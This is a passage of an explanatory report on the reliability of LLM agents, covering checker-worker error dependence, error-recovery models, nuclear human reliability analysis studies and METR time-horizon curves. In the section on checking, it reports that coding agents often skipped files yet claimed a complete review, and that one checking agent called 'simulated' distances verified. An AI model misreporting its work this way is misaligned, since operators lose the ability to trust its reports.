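For an agent, a useful cue might be an error message or a failed test. Errors are much harder to notice when the wrong result looks normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools. Agents reported a problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value.

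### When the checker shares the worker's assumptions

Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and its checker misses 10% of errors when the two are independent. Then 0.5% of steps contain an uncorrected error. If both misread the instructions in the same way, the checker will miss more. THERP's dependence equations give these results for a task of 20 steps:

| Dependence between worker and checker | Errors missed | Steps left wrong | Whole-task success |
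|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.50% | 90% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.73% | 86% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 1.14% | 79% |
| High | 55% | 2.75% | 57% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% | 36% |

At high dependence, replacing the checker with a more skilled one hardly helps. A checker that would catch every error if it worked independently would still miss half of the worker's errors, and whole-task success would rise only from 57% to 60%. The operator would gain more by giving the checker different evidence, such as the original customer request instead of the worker's summary of it.

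The table assumes that the agent repairs every error the checker finds. It also leaves out false alarms, which can lead an agent to damage correct work while trying to fix it.

These figures can get much worse if the checker sometimes skips the check. If an otherwise independent checker skips one step in five, it misses 28% of errors, and whole-task success falls from 90% to about 75%. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The operator should therefore confirm from the log that the checker opened each file, instead of relying on its report.

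A check that catches 90% of errors would leave more errors than no check only if it made the worker's error rate rise more than tenfold. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case, and they reject as a misconception the objection that workers become careless when they know someone will check their work.

### Do models miss the same errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A different leading model may therefore be a less independent checker than an operator would hope. But the measure covers models answering the same question, whereas a checker sees the worker's answer, so it might spot an error it would have made itself or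 accept one it would have avoided.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tests checking directly, using questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers, each in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written the answer. Even after accounting for some models accepting more answers in general and some wrong answers being more convincing, the models had consistently higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers. Hiding the author and clearing the context therefore aren't enough to make a model an independent checker of its own work.

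Different models make different mistakes when checking work, however. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines how leading models judge agents' work against a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict and treated optional conditions as mandatory. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview often accepted partial reasoning or near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 remained strict about facts and formatting. Two checkers that make different mistakes can catch more errors than one, but if either can reject the work, there will also be more false alarms.

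Detection also depends on the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that models detect a missing premise in a chain of reasoning less often than a contradiction or a fabrication, and that human readers have the same difficulty. A checklist may help with omissions, because the checker can look for each required item instead of having to notice that one is missing. In Swain and Guttmann's estimates, written materials halve a human checker's miss rate.

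None of these results gives a miss rate that an operator can use directly in a forecast. The operator can measure one by mixing errors the worker agent made in real runs with correct work, then counting how many of the errors the checker accepts. Errors invented for the test may be easier to spot than real ones. If the checker misses 30% of the real errors, 1.5% of steps remain wrong in the example above, and the agent completes 74% of 20-step tasks. The operator doesn't need to choose a THERP dependence level, because the measured 30% already includes the effect of shared assumptions.

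### A model of errors and repairs

So far, each error has had one chance of being caught. An agent may also discover an error several steps later. A simple way to represent this is to treat the run as either clean or contaminated after each step. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$. A run that starts clean is clean after $n$ steps with probability

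$$\frac{r}{q+r} + \frac{q}{q+r}(1-q-r)^n$$

With a 5% chance of contamination per step, the results are:

| Recovery per step | Clean after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% | Nearly 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With no recovery, the formula reduces to the independent-step prediction. With recovery, its second term shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, and the probability of success levels off at $r/(q+r)$, where recovery corrects runs as fast as new errors put them off track. At 50% recovery per step, the probability levels off within about five steps.

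This calculation treats every error as repairable. An agent can correct a wrong address in a draft, but it may be too late once the parcel is mailed. Wang and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, which the run can't leave. Suppose that a contaminated run has a 50% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of irreversible failure at each step. About one contamination in 11 then ends in irreversible failure. The chance of finishing clean is 85% after 20 steps, 61% after 100 and 11% after 500. The chance of success again depends on the task's length, although it falls much more slowly than it would without recovery.

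Trying to recover can itself cause irreversible harm. If an agent sends a payment but the confirmation gets lost, it may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each write carried a unique key that let the receiving service recognize a repeat. An operator who can run only a limited number of checks should probably put them just before payments, messages to customers and permanent deletions.

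*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for work that an agent can undo. The system saves matching copies of the agent's context and working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This approach raised task success compared with the other methods they tested. Restoring both parts avoids the mismatch in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, where the history was corrected but the grid it described still contained the error. However, AgentRewind can't restore systems outside the operator's control.

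### How often do agents recover?

*When to Intervene?* covers 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, both successful and failed, by agents that used websites and desktop applications. Two language models labeled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 errors, or 52%, without outside help. They recovered from 55% of errors in the desktop tasks and 33% in the web tasks. Among the three models on the desktop tasks, the recovery rate ranged from 46% to 66%, and the model that made the most errors per run recovered least often. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

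In about a quarter of the recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognizing the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then use the information it already had to choose the right product.

This 52% is the share of errors that agents eventually fixed, so an operator shouldn't enter it as $r$ in the two-state model, where $r$ is the chance of fixing an error at each step. With a 50% chance of recovery at each step, about one error in 1,000 would remain after ten steps. In the study, nearly half of the errors remained when the run ended, though many of the successful recoveries took only a few steps. This suggests that agents fix some errors quickly and never fix others.

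If so, task length still matters even when agents can recover. Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong and quickly repairs 55% of those errors, but the rest are permanent. Each step then leaves a permanent error 2.25% of the time, so the agent completes 63% of 20-step tasks but only 10% of 100-step tasks. The two-state model gives 91% for both. Some of the unrepaired errors probably occurred near the end of a run, when the agent had little time left to fix them, so this calculation may be too pessimistic.

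Smaller models can do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps on customer-service and tool-use tasks, as judged by a stronger model. It corrected all of its errors in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

Automatic checks can help, but only with errors they can evaluate. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests software that checks a model's reasoning as the model writes it and prompts a correction when it finds a mistake. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B (about 15% fewer failures), from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B (about 5% fewer) and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B (about 2% fewer). Token use rose by 6–7%. The software can't check claims in ordinary prose, and it helps only if the model can reach the right answer after the correction.

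### What happened in 95 failed runs

Evidence against the error was available in 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. For instance, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

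An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop.

The language model Claude annotated the runs, and the study includes no measure of agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. Earlier researchers had labeled the decisive mistake by hand in 88 of the runs. In 59% of those, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human label. The origin and the decisive mistake can be at different steps, because a false belief can enter a plan well before the agent acts on it.

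A sample of failures can't provide a recovery rate, and the way the study selected errors makes the lack of successful responses much less surprising. For each run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. A fault that the agents fully repaired would normally not meet this definition. Some runs did contain successful repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human label did, mostly because the human had labeled a real error that the agents later fixed.

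The study is more useful for choosing checks. Claude judged that restoring the agents' state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs, but nobody reran the tasks with such a judge to measure how many failures it would have prevented.

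### How small can a joint probability be?

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can produce a tiny number. If a worker makes a serious error once in 100 attempts and each of two checkers misses one error in 100, the product is one in a million. A cause that the calculation leaves out, such as a fault that affects all three, may well be more common than that.

A 2005 NRC guide suggested that analysts should not set the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence below about 1 in 100,000 unless they could justify it. This limit is separate from SPAR-H's floor for a single error. Whaley and colleagues consulted the people who wrote the guide and report that the limit's main purpose was to make analysts consider dependence between the failures. An analyst may go lower with good reason to expect little or no dependence.

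Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, note that analysts have often treated the lower limit on joint human error probabilities as absolute, and they give several arguments for having a limit. A sequence with a very low calculated probability can drop out of the analysis, so a reviewer never sees that it depended on a doubtful assumption of independence. Methods for assessing dependence also vary widely in quality, and they leave out influences such as a poor safety culture or a crew member's sudden illness.

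But a fixed limit can distort the results. Suppose the same heart attack, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, would make the crew's response fail in two accident sequences. If the analyst applies the limit to each sequence separately, the total counts the heart attack twice. An accident sequence with two or three chances to recover can also end up with the same probability as one with four or five. And the limit doesn't show the plant's managers what to improve.

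For most agent workflows, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would make no difference because the failure rates are far higher. It could matter for a payment system with several layers of checking, but the nuclear figure has no special relevance there. If the worker and both checkers rely on the same incorrect contract in one run in 1,000, the system will fail at least that often, which is at least 100 times the nuclear limit.

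An operator can get a more relevant upper limit on the failure rate by testing the whole system. If the safeguards together let no error through in $n$ independent, realistic runs, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such runs, the operator can rule out a rate above about 0.1% but has no direct evidence that the rate is as low as one in a million. To claim a much lower rate, the operator would need a good reason to believe that the safeguards fail independently.

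These tests need to include the harness, because a fault there can bypass every checker. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that a content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The operator should count the risk of such a fault once for the whole run, because adding a 0.1% allowance to each of 20 steps would turn a single 0.1% risk into about 2%.

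## How accurate are these methods for human work?

HRA estimates can be wrong in three ways. They can differ from the rate at which people actually fail, rank an easy task as harder than a difficult one, or vary with the analyst who produced them. A method may do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, analysts who use the same THERP table tend to agree even if the table is wrong.

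### Do the probabilities match?

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 analysts to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates were known. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method developed for nuclear fuel reprocessing. On average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate, but only 38% within a factor of three. Scores on the factor-of-ten test ranged from 60% to 87%, and the best HEART score was about 77%, according to *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, which applies HEART to giving patients drugs.

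More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten, which is a wide margin. If people get a task wrong 1% of the time, any estimate between 0.1% and 10% falls within it.

The largest test against observed performance is *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 human failure events. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had done. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that previous benchmarks had focused more on comparing methods with one another, which can't reveal an error that all the methods share.

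The study used two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. In one kind, a tube ruptured inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find the damaged generator and isolate it. In the complex version of this accident, the radiation readings that would normally identify the generator had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

Many teams predicted failure probabilities that were too low for the hardest events. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP that is supposed to give cautious estimates. The team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for an event that every crew failed. For two easier events, it predicted 2.5% and 0.4%, and the crews failed two times in 14 and once in 14. If those two predictions had been right, results at least that bad would each have had about a 5% chance.

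The crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked through the emergency procedure. The team had assumed that diagnosis would end once the crews opened the right procedure. Other teams noticed the conditions that later caused trouble but didn't raise their probabilities to match.

Some predictions were much too high. In the second kind of accident, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start an emergency form of cooling called bleed and feed before the generators boil dry. Seven of ten crews missed that deadline in the complex version, but all seven then started the cooling in time to protect the reactor core. Because they applied THERP's dependence model, most teams had predicted a much higher chance that a crew that missed the first deadline would also fail to protect the core.

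The ASEP team put that chance of failure at 31%, mainly because it made a cautious assumption about the time available for diagnosis. At that rate, seven crews would all succeed only about 7% of the time. The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to the new information a crew receives after a failure, and less to whether the same people are using the same procedure in the same room.

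No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so an analyst can't assume that a simple method will err on the side of caution and therefore be safe for a first screening.

### Do the methods rank tasks correctly?

Ranking tasks by error rate is an easier test, because the order can be right even if every estimate is ten times too high. In Kirwan's study, 23 of the 30 analysts gave estimates with a statistically significant correlation to the real error rates, so most could at least tell error-prone tasks from safer ones.

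As a group, the teams in the Halden study ranked the tube-rupture events fairly well. Their predictions put the four hardest events in the right order but hardly distinguished between the five easiest. Individual teams did worse, and many of their rankings didn't match the observed difficulty. Some teams gave events of very different difficulty probabilities less than a factor of ten apart, even when they had noted the difference in their written analyses.

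The NRC later supported a smaller study at a US plant, with four crews and nine teams of analysts. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, give the results for the four events with data:

| Event | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump after losing cooling water | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
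| Isolate a ruptured steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Start bleed and feed | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no other complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

Most methods ranked these events correctly, except that some reversed the top two. Many teams also gave the hardest event too low a failure probability, so they had missed something about it, and the reversal can't be fully excused by the difference of only one crew between the top two failure counts.

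The difficulty rankings in both studies depend partly on judgment. Failure counts couldn't separate the events that every crew completed, so the researchers also considered how much the crews struggled. A method that matches these rankings agrees with experts who watched the crews, which is useful evidence but weaker than agreement with a long record of failures.

### Do two analysts agree?

The Halden study found large differences between the teams' predictions. Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the rest typically differed by a factor of about ten for the loss-of-feedwater events and up to 100 for the tube ruptures. But with one exception, only one team used each method, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analysts had caused a difference.

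The US study had at least two teams for each of its four main methods. Estimates from teams using the same method were usually within about a factor of ten of each other. Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the agreement was better than expected. Many of the analysts already knew the Halden results, they may have understood US crews better, and this time they could visit the plant, watch a crew and interview the trainers.

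The agreement was partly luck, because the NRC found that teams with similar totals often had different reasons for them. One team might attribute most of the risk to misdiagnosis and another to mistakes in carrying out the response. These explanations call for different remedies, such as clearer displays to prevent misdiagnosis and better-labeled controls to prevent mistakes in the response.

The two ASEP teams show how such differences arise. They agreed about the crews' stress and about which actions were routine, yet one team's error probabilities for carrying out the response were about ten times as high as the other's. They had applied different rules, all allowed by ASEP, and the team with the higher probabilities had divided the work into more steps. For the hardest event, after interviews with the trainers, one team concluded that the crews' experience would help them, and the other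 that their training was inadequate.

Estimates of how long an action takes also varied widely. Two teams using the same EPRI software gave these times:

| Action | First team | Second team | Actual crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bleed and feed | 21 min | 13 min | 10–17 min |
| Isolate the generator after a loss of feedwater | 15 min | Over 40 min | 34 min to over an hour |
| Isolate the generator with no other complications | 12 min | 10 min | 14–21 min |

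When a deadline is close, a small change in the estimated time can greatly change the calculated failure probability. For the coolant pumps, the crews had about eight minutes, and changing the estimated time from seven minutes to nine raised the calculated failure probability from 1% to 100%.

More thorough interviews generally led to better predictions among the teams using this approach. But analysts disagreed about what error probability to start from for an easy task. Every team in the US study correctly identified the uncomplicated tube rupture as the easiest event, but their probabilities for it varied widely. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has no agreed error probability for good conditions.

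### Why rare failures are so hard to test

By the NRC's calculation, if all 14 crews succeed, the 90% range for the true probability of failure runs from 0.01% to 13%. The result is therefore consistent with a prediction of 0.1% and with one of 10%. Nearly all the predictions for the easier tube-rupture events fell within such ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence that the predictions were accurate.

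With seven failures among ten crews, the upper end of the range is only about twice the lower end, so the evidence that the methods underestimate failure is strongest for the hardest events. Researchers also deliberately made some scenarios difficult so that they would see failures. The tests are therefore most informative about situations in which people fail often, whereas the probabilities in a plant's risk analysis are usually small.

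The US study had even fewer crews. If the true failure rate for an event were 40%, four crews would still all succeed about 13% of the time.

Recruiting more crews is not a simple solution. The 14 crews at Halden all came from one plant with two reactors, and repeating a scenario with the same crew doesn't help much, because the crew will remember it.

A count of successes also doesn't show how the crews succeeded. In the complex loss-of-feedwater scenario, two of the three crews that met the deadline did so by accident. They had let the reactor pressure rise too high, and the procedure required them to start bleed and feed for that reason. The simulator also had computer screens instead of the conventional panels in the crews' own control room, and one of the usual operators was absent, which raised the workload for the others.

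### Criticisms and replies

Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) argue in *Human Reliability Analysis* that current methods are unfit for complex modern organizations. One of their main objections is that dividing work into small steps misses how people's circumstances shape what they do. The loss-of-feedwater scenario illustrates this. Two of the three water-level gauges had failed, and those two would never show the condition for starting bleed and feed. Most crews were busy trying to restore the water supply, as the procedure instructed, and didn't question the readings. An analyst who checked each instruction separately could easily miss this conflict between two reasonable goals.

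Newer methods such as ATHEANA are meant to solve this problem by having analysts work out how a situation could lead a competent crew to make a mistake. In the Halden study, analysts who worked this way gave richer accounts, which often described what the crews did. Their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate, because the methods offered no reliable way to convert a good account into a probability.

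Many methods also assume a typical crew, but the real crews differed considerably in leadership, communication and willingness to act without explicit instructions. An average error rate may be correct across all the crews but can still be a poor forecast for any one of them.

Adhikari and colleagues add that HRA concentrates on operators who depart from normal practice, although many failures begin with the system's designers. In a survey of 61 failures in drinking water distribution, they counted 172 error conditions, of which 65 were human errors and 62 were hidden design errors.

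Critics also object that little data supports the multipliers for working conditions, as the origin of SPAR-H's values shows. In the NRC's studies, choosing the wrong factors or giving them the wrong strength made some estimates too high and others too low. Methods based on multipliers sometimes produced reasonable probabilities, particularly for easy events, without identifying everything that affected the crews. Liao and colleagues couldn't determine whether this was a real strength or a coincidence.

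False precision can mislead people who use the results. A probability of 0.018 looks like a measurement, even when another competent analyst might have calculated 0.18. Adhikari and colleagues warn that managers and regulators may trust the models too much and overlook behavior that the models leave out.

They nevertheless suggest that HRA has its greatest effect in improving a system's design, where even a rough ranking of possible errors can help engineers. On this view, it is useful to find that one poorly marked switch contributes far more risk than the others, whether its error probability is 1% or 5%.

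The test results support this defense only in part. Analysts can usually separate very hard tasks from easy ones, but their rankings are less reliable when the differences are moderate. In the US study, teams that agreed on the total often disagreed about its cause, which an engineer needs to know to find a remedy. The defense is most convincing when one weak point still stands out clearly after analysts change the doubtful assumptions.

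### What newer data programs have changed

Better data could at least improve the figures that analysts start from. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, compared three methods and recommended creating a database of values from nuclear experience. Three programs have since taken different approaches to the problem:

- **SACADA**, which the NRC developed with the operator of the South Texas nuclear plant, collects instructors' records of how crews perform in routine simulator training.
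- **HuREX**, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, provides a standard way of extracting errors, and the opportunities for error, from simulator recordings.
- **SHEEP**, led by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and in South Korea, uses simplified simulators and includes students as well as professional operators, so that researchers can run many more trials.

These programs yield more data because they count errors in small tasks as well as failures of a whole response. One training session may include dozens of opportunities to misread a gauge or skip an instruction. If 50 crews each have 40 such opportunities, researchers have 2,000 observations instead of 50. The observations aren't fully independent, since a weak crew may make several of the errors. Students may also fail for different reasons than licensed operators do.

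Methods have begun to draw on this broader evidence. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA (2022) includes human error data that analysts use to set base error probabilities for three factors: scenario familiarity, information reliability and task complexity. Weights for the other 17 factors adjust the result. The NRC began developing the IDHEAS methods partly to reduce differences between analysts.

Even with more data on small tasks, an analyst still has to judge which tasks matter and which conditions apply. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's persistent limitations. Finding out whether the larger databases have made whole-task predictions more accurate would require a new blind test against crew performance.

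### What a factor of three does to a 20-step task

In Kirwan's study, most estimates were wrong by more than a factor of three. An error of that size in a single step may be tolerable, but it can change the forecast for a long task completely. If all 20 steps have to succeed and they fail independently, the chance of completing the task is:

| Estimated error rate per step | If the true rate is a third as high | If the estimate is right | If the true rate is three times as high |
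|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 94% | 82% | 54% |
| 5% | 71% | 36% | 4% |

If the estimated failure rate is 1% per step, the operator can't tell whether the task will fail about one time in 16 or nearly half the time. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the task's chance of success could be anywhere from 12% to 98%, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast. The same relative error matters much less when the steps are very reliable.

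Overestimates of the error rate for some steps can partly offset underestimates for others. Suppose a method predicts a 1% error rate for each of 20 steps, which gives the task an 82% chance of success. If the true rate is 3% for ten of the steps and 0.33% for the other ten, the chance of success is 71%. The errors don't fully cancel because tripling a 1% error rate adds two percentage points, while dividing it by three removes only two-thirds of a point.

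An analyst's errors may not cancel out even this much. In the US study, one ASEP team gave lower probabilities than the other for every event with data, so an analyst who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the rest.

Counting an AI agent's failures can narrow the range. Ten failures in 1,000 independent trials of a typical step give a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.8% for its error rate. If all 20 steps share that rate, the predicted success rate for the task is between 69% and 90%. This is much narrower than the 54% to 94% range from a factor-of-three uncertainty in the error rate, but it accounts only for the limited number of trials.

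## How does agent success fall as tasks get longer?

The best-known measurements of agent success by task length come from METR, a research nonprofit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's method, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled humans on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They summarized each agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

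### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone familiar with the code might need much less time. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

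The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

An agent attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

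$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The odds of failure are $(t/h)^{\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 1, doubling the human time doubles the odds of failure. An increase in human time multiplies the odds of failure, as a bad working condition does in the odds form of SPAR-H.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% success, the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

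Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

### The latest figures and their limits

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has apparently widened as agents have improved:

| Agent | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
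| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

The first row comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and the second from tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The third comes from METR's March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, and the note's figures imply the 80% horizon. The rows aren't strictly comparable because, between the second and third, the suite changed and METR corrected an error in its curve fitting.

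The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The suite contains few tasks that the best agents fail, and when METR announced it in January, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times (METR, 2026). A handful of tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the agent had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks.

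When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

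The trend is more certain than any one agent's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

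METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. The true gap could be smaller, because the METR-based estimates were extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. Still, an operator can't apply METR's horizons to a different kind of work.

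### The half-life model

Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. In his model, an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human time. This is a constant hazard rate, and it gives agents a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of short tasks completes 81% of tasks twice as long.

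Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. This is the independent-step prediction, with length measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in steps. Dividing the chain more finely doesn't change the total risk, so six ten-minute subtasks carry the same risk as one 60-minute task. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

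Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier errors. If they often repaired their mistakes, a failed subtask wouldn't have to end the run.

Ord's evidence for the model was fairly informal. He drew exponential curves over METR's graphs for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as the logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He called for a proper statistical comparison. The model predicts an 80% horizon that is 32% of the 50% horizon, because $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$ is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's 15. The model fits later agents much worse. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's 25, and nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, compared with about 70 minutes.

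Even in the original data, human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate predicts 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also gave a more mundane explanation: the human data pooled people of different ability, and the stronger ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

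### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change with length. It adds a shape parameter $k$ to Ord's formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, rises with task length if $k$ is above 1, and falls if $k$ is below 1. If $k$ is 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is about 40% of the hazard at one hour.

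Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for AI models, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Every model's $k$ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin, and this persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord also noted that newer models had a lower hazard at every length, while $k$ had changed little over the years.

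Near the 50% horizon, the choice of $k$ makes only a modest difference. For high reliability, the difference is enormous:

| Shape $k$ | Success at half the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 71% | 25% | 1/3.1 | 1/69 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 27% | 1/3.5 | 1/110 |
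| 0.6 | 63% | 35% | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 (humans) | 58% | 41% | 1/21 | 1/93,000 |

The human $k$ of 0.37 fits the data that had puzzled Ord. With that value and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, people should complete 22% of 12-hour tasks.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower $k$ does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. The agent with the higher $k$ is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants a chain of short stages to work nearly every time.

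### Why the curve doesn't reveal the cause

A falling hazard in METR's data doesn't show that an agent that has got through the first four hours of a job is less likely to fail in the fifth, because METR records whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. The success rates at one hour and eight hours also come from different sets of tasks. In a medical survival study, by contrast, researchers follow the same patients and know when each one died.

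At least four other things could push $k$ below 1, even if the agent were equally likely to fail at every step of every run. One is the mixing of easy and hard tasks described earlier. Ord pointed this out in 2025, noting that the hazard could be constant for each task even if it did not appear constant in the aggregate.

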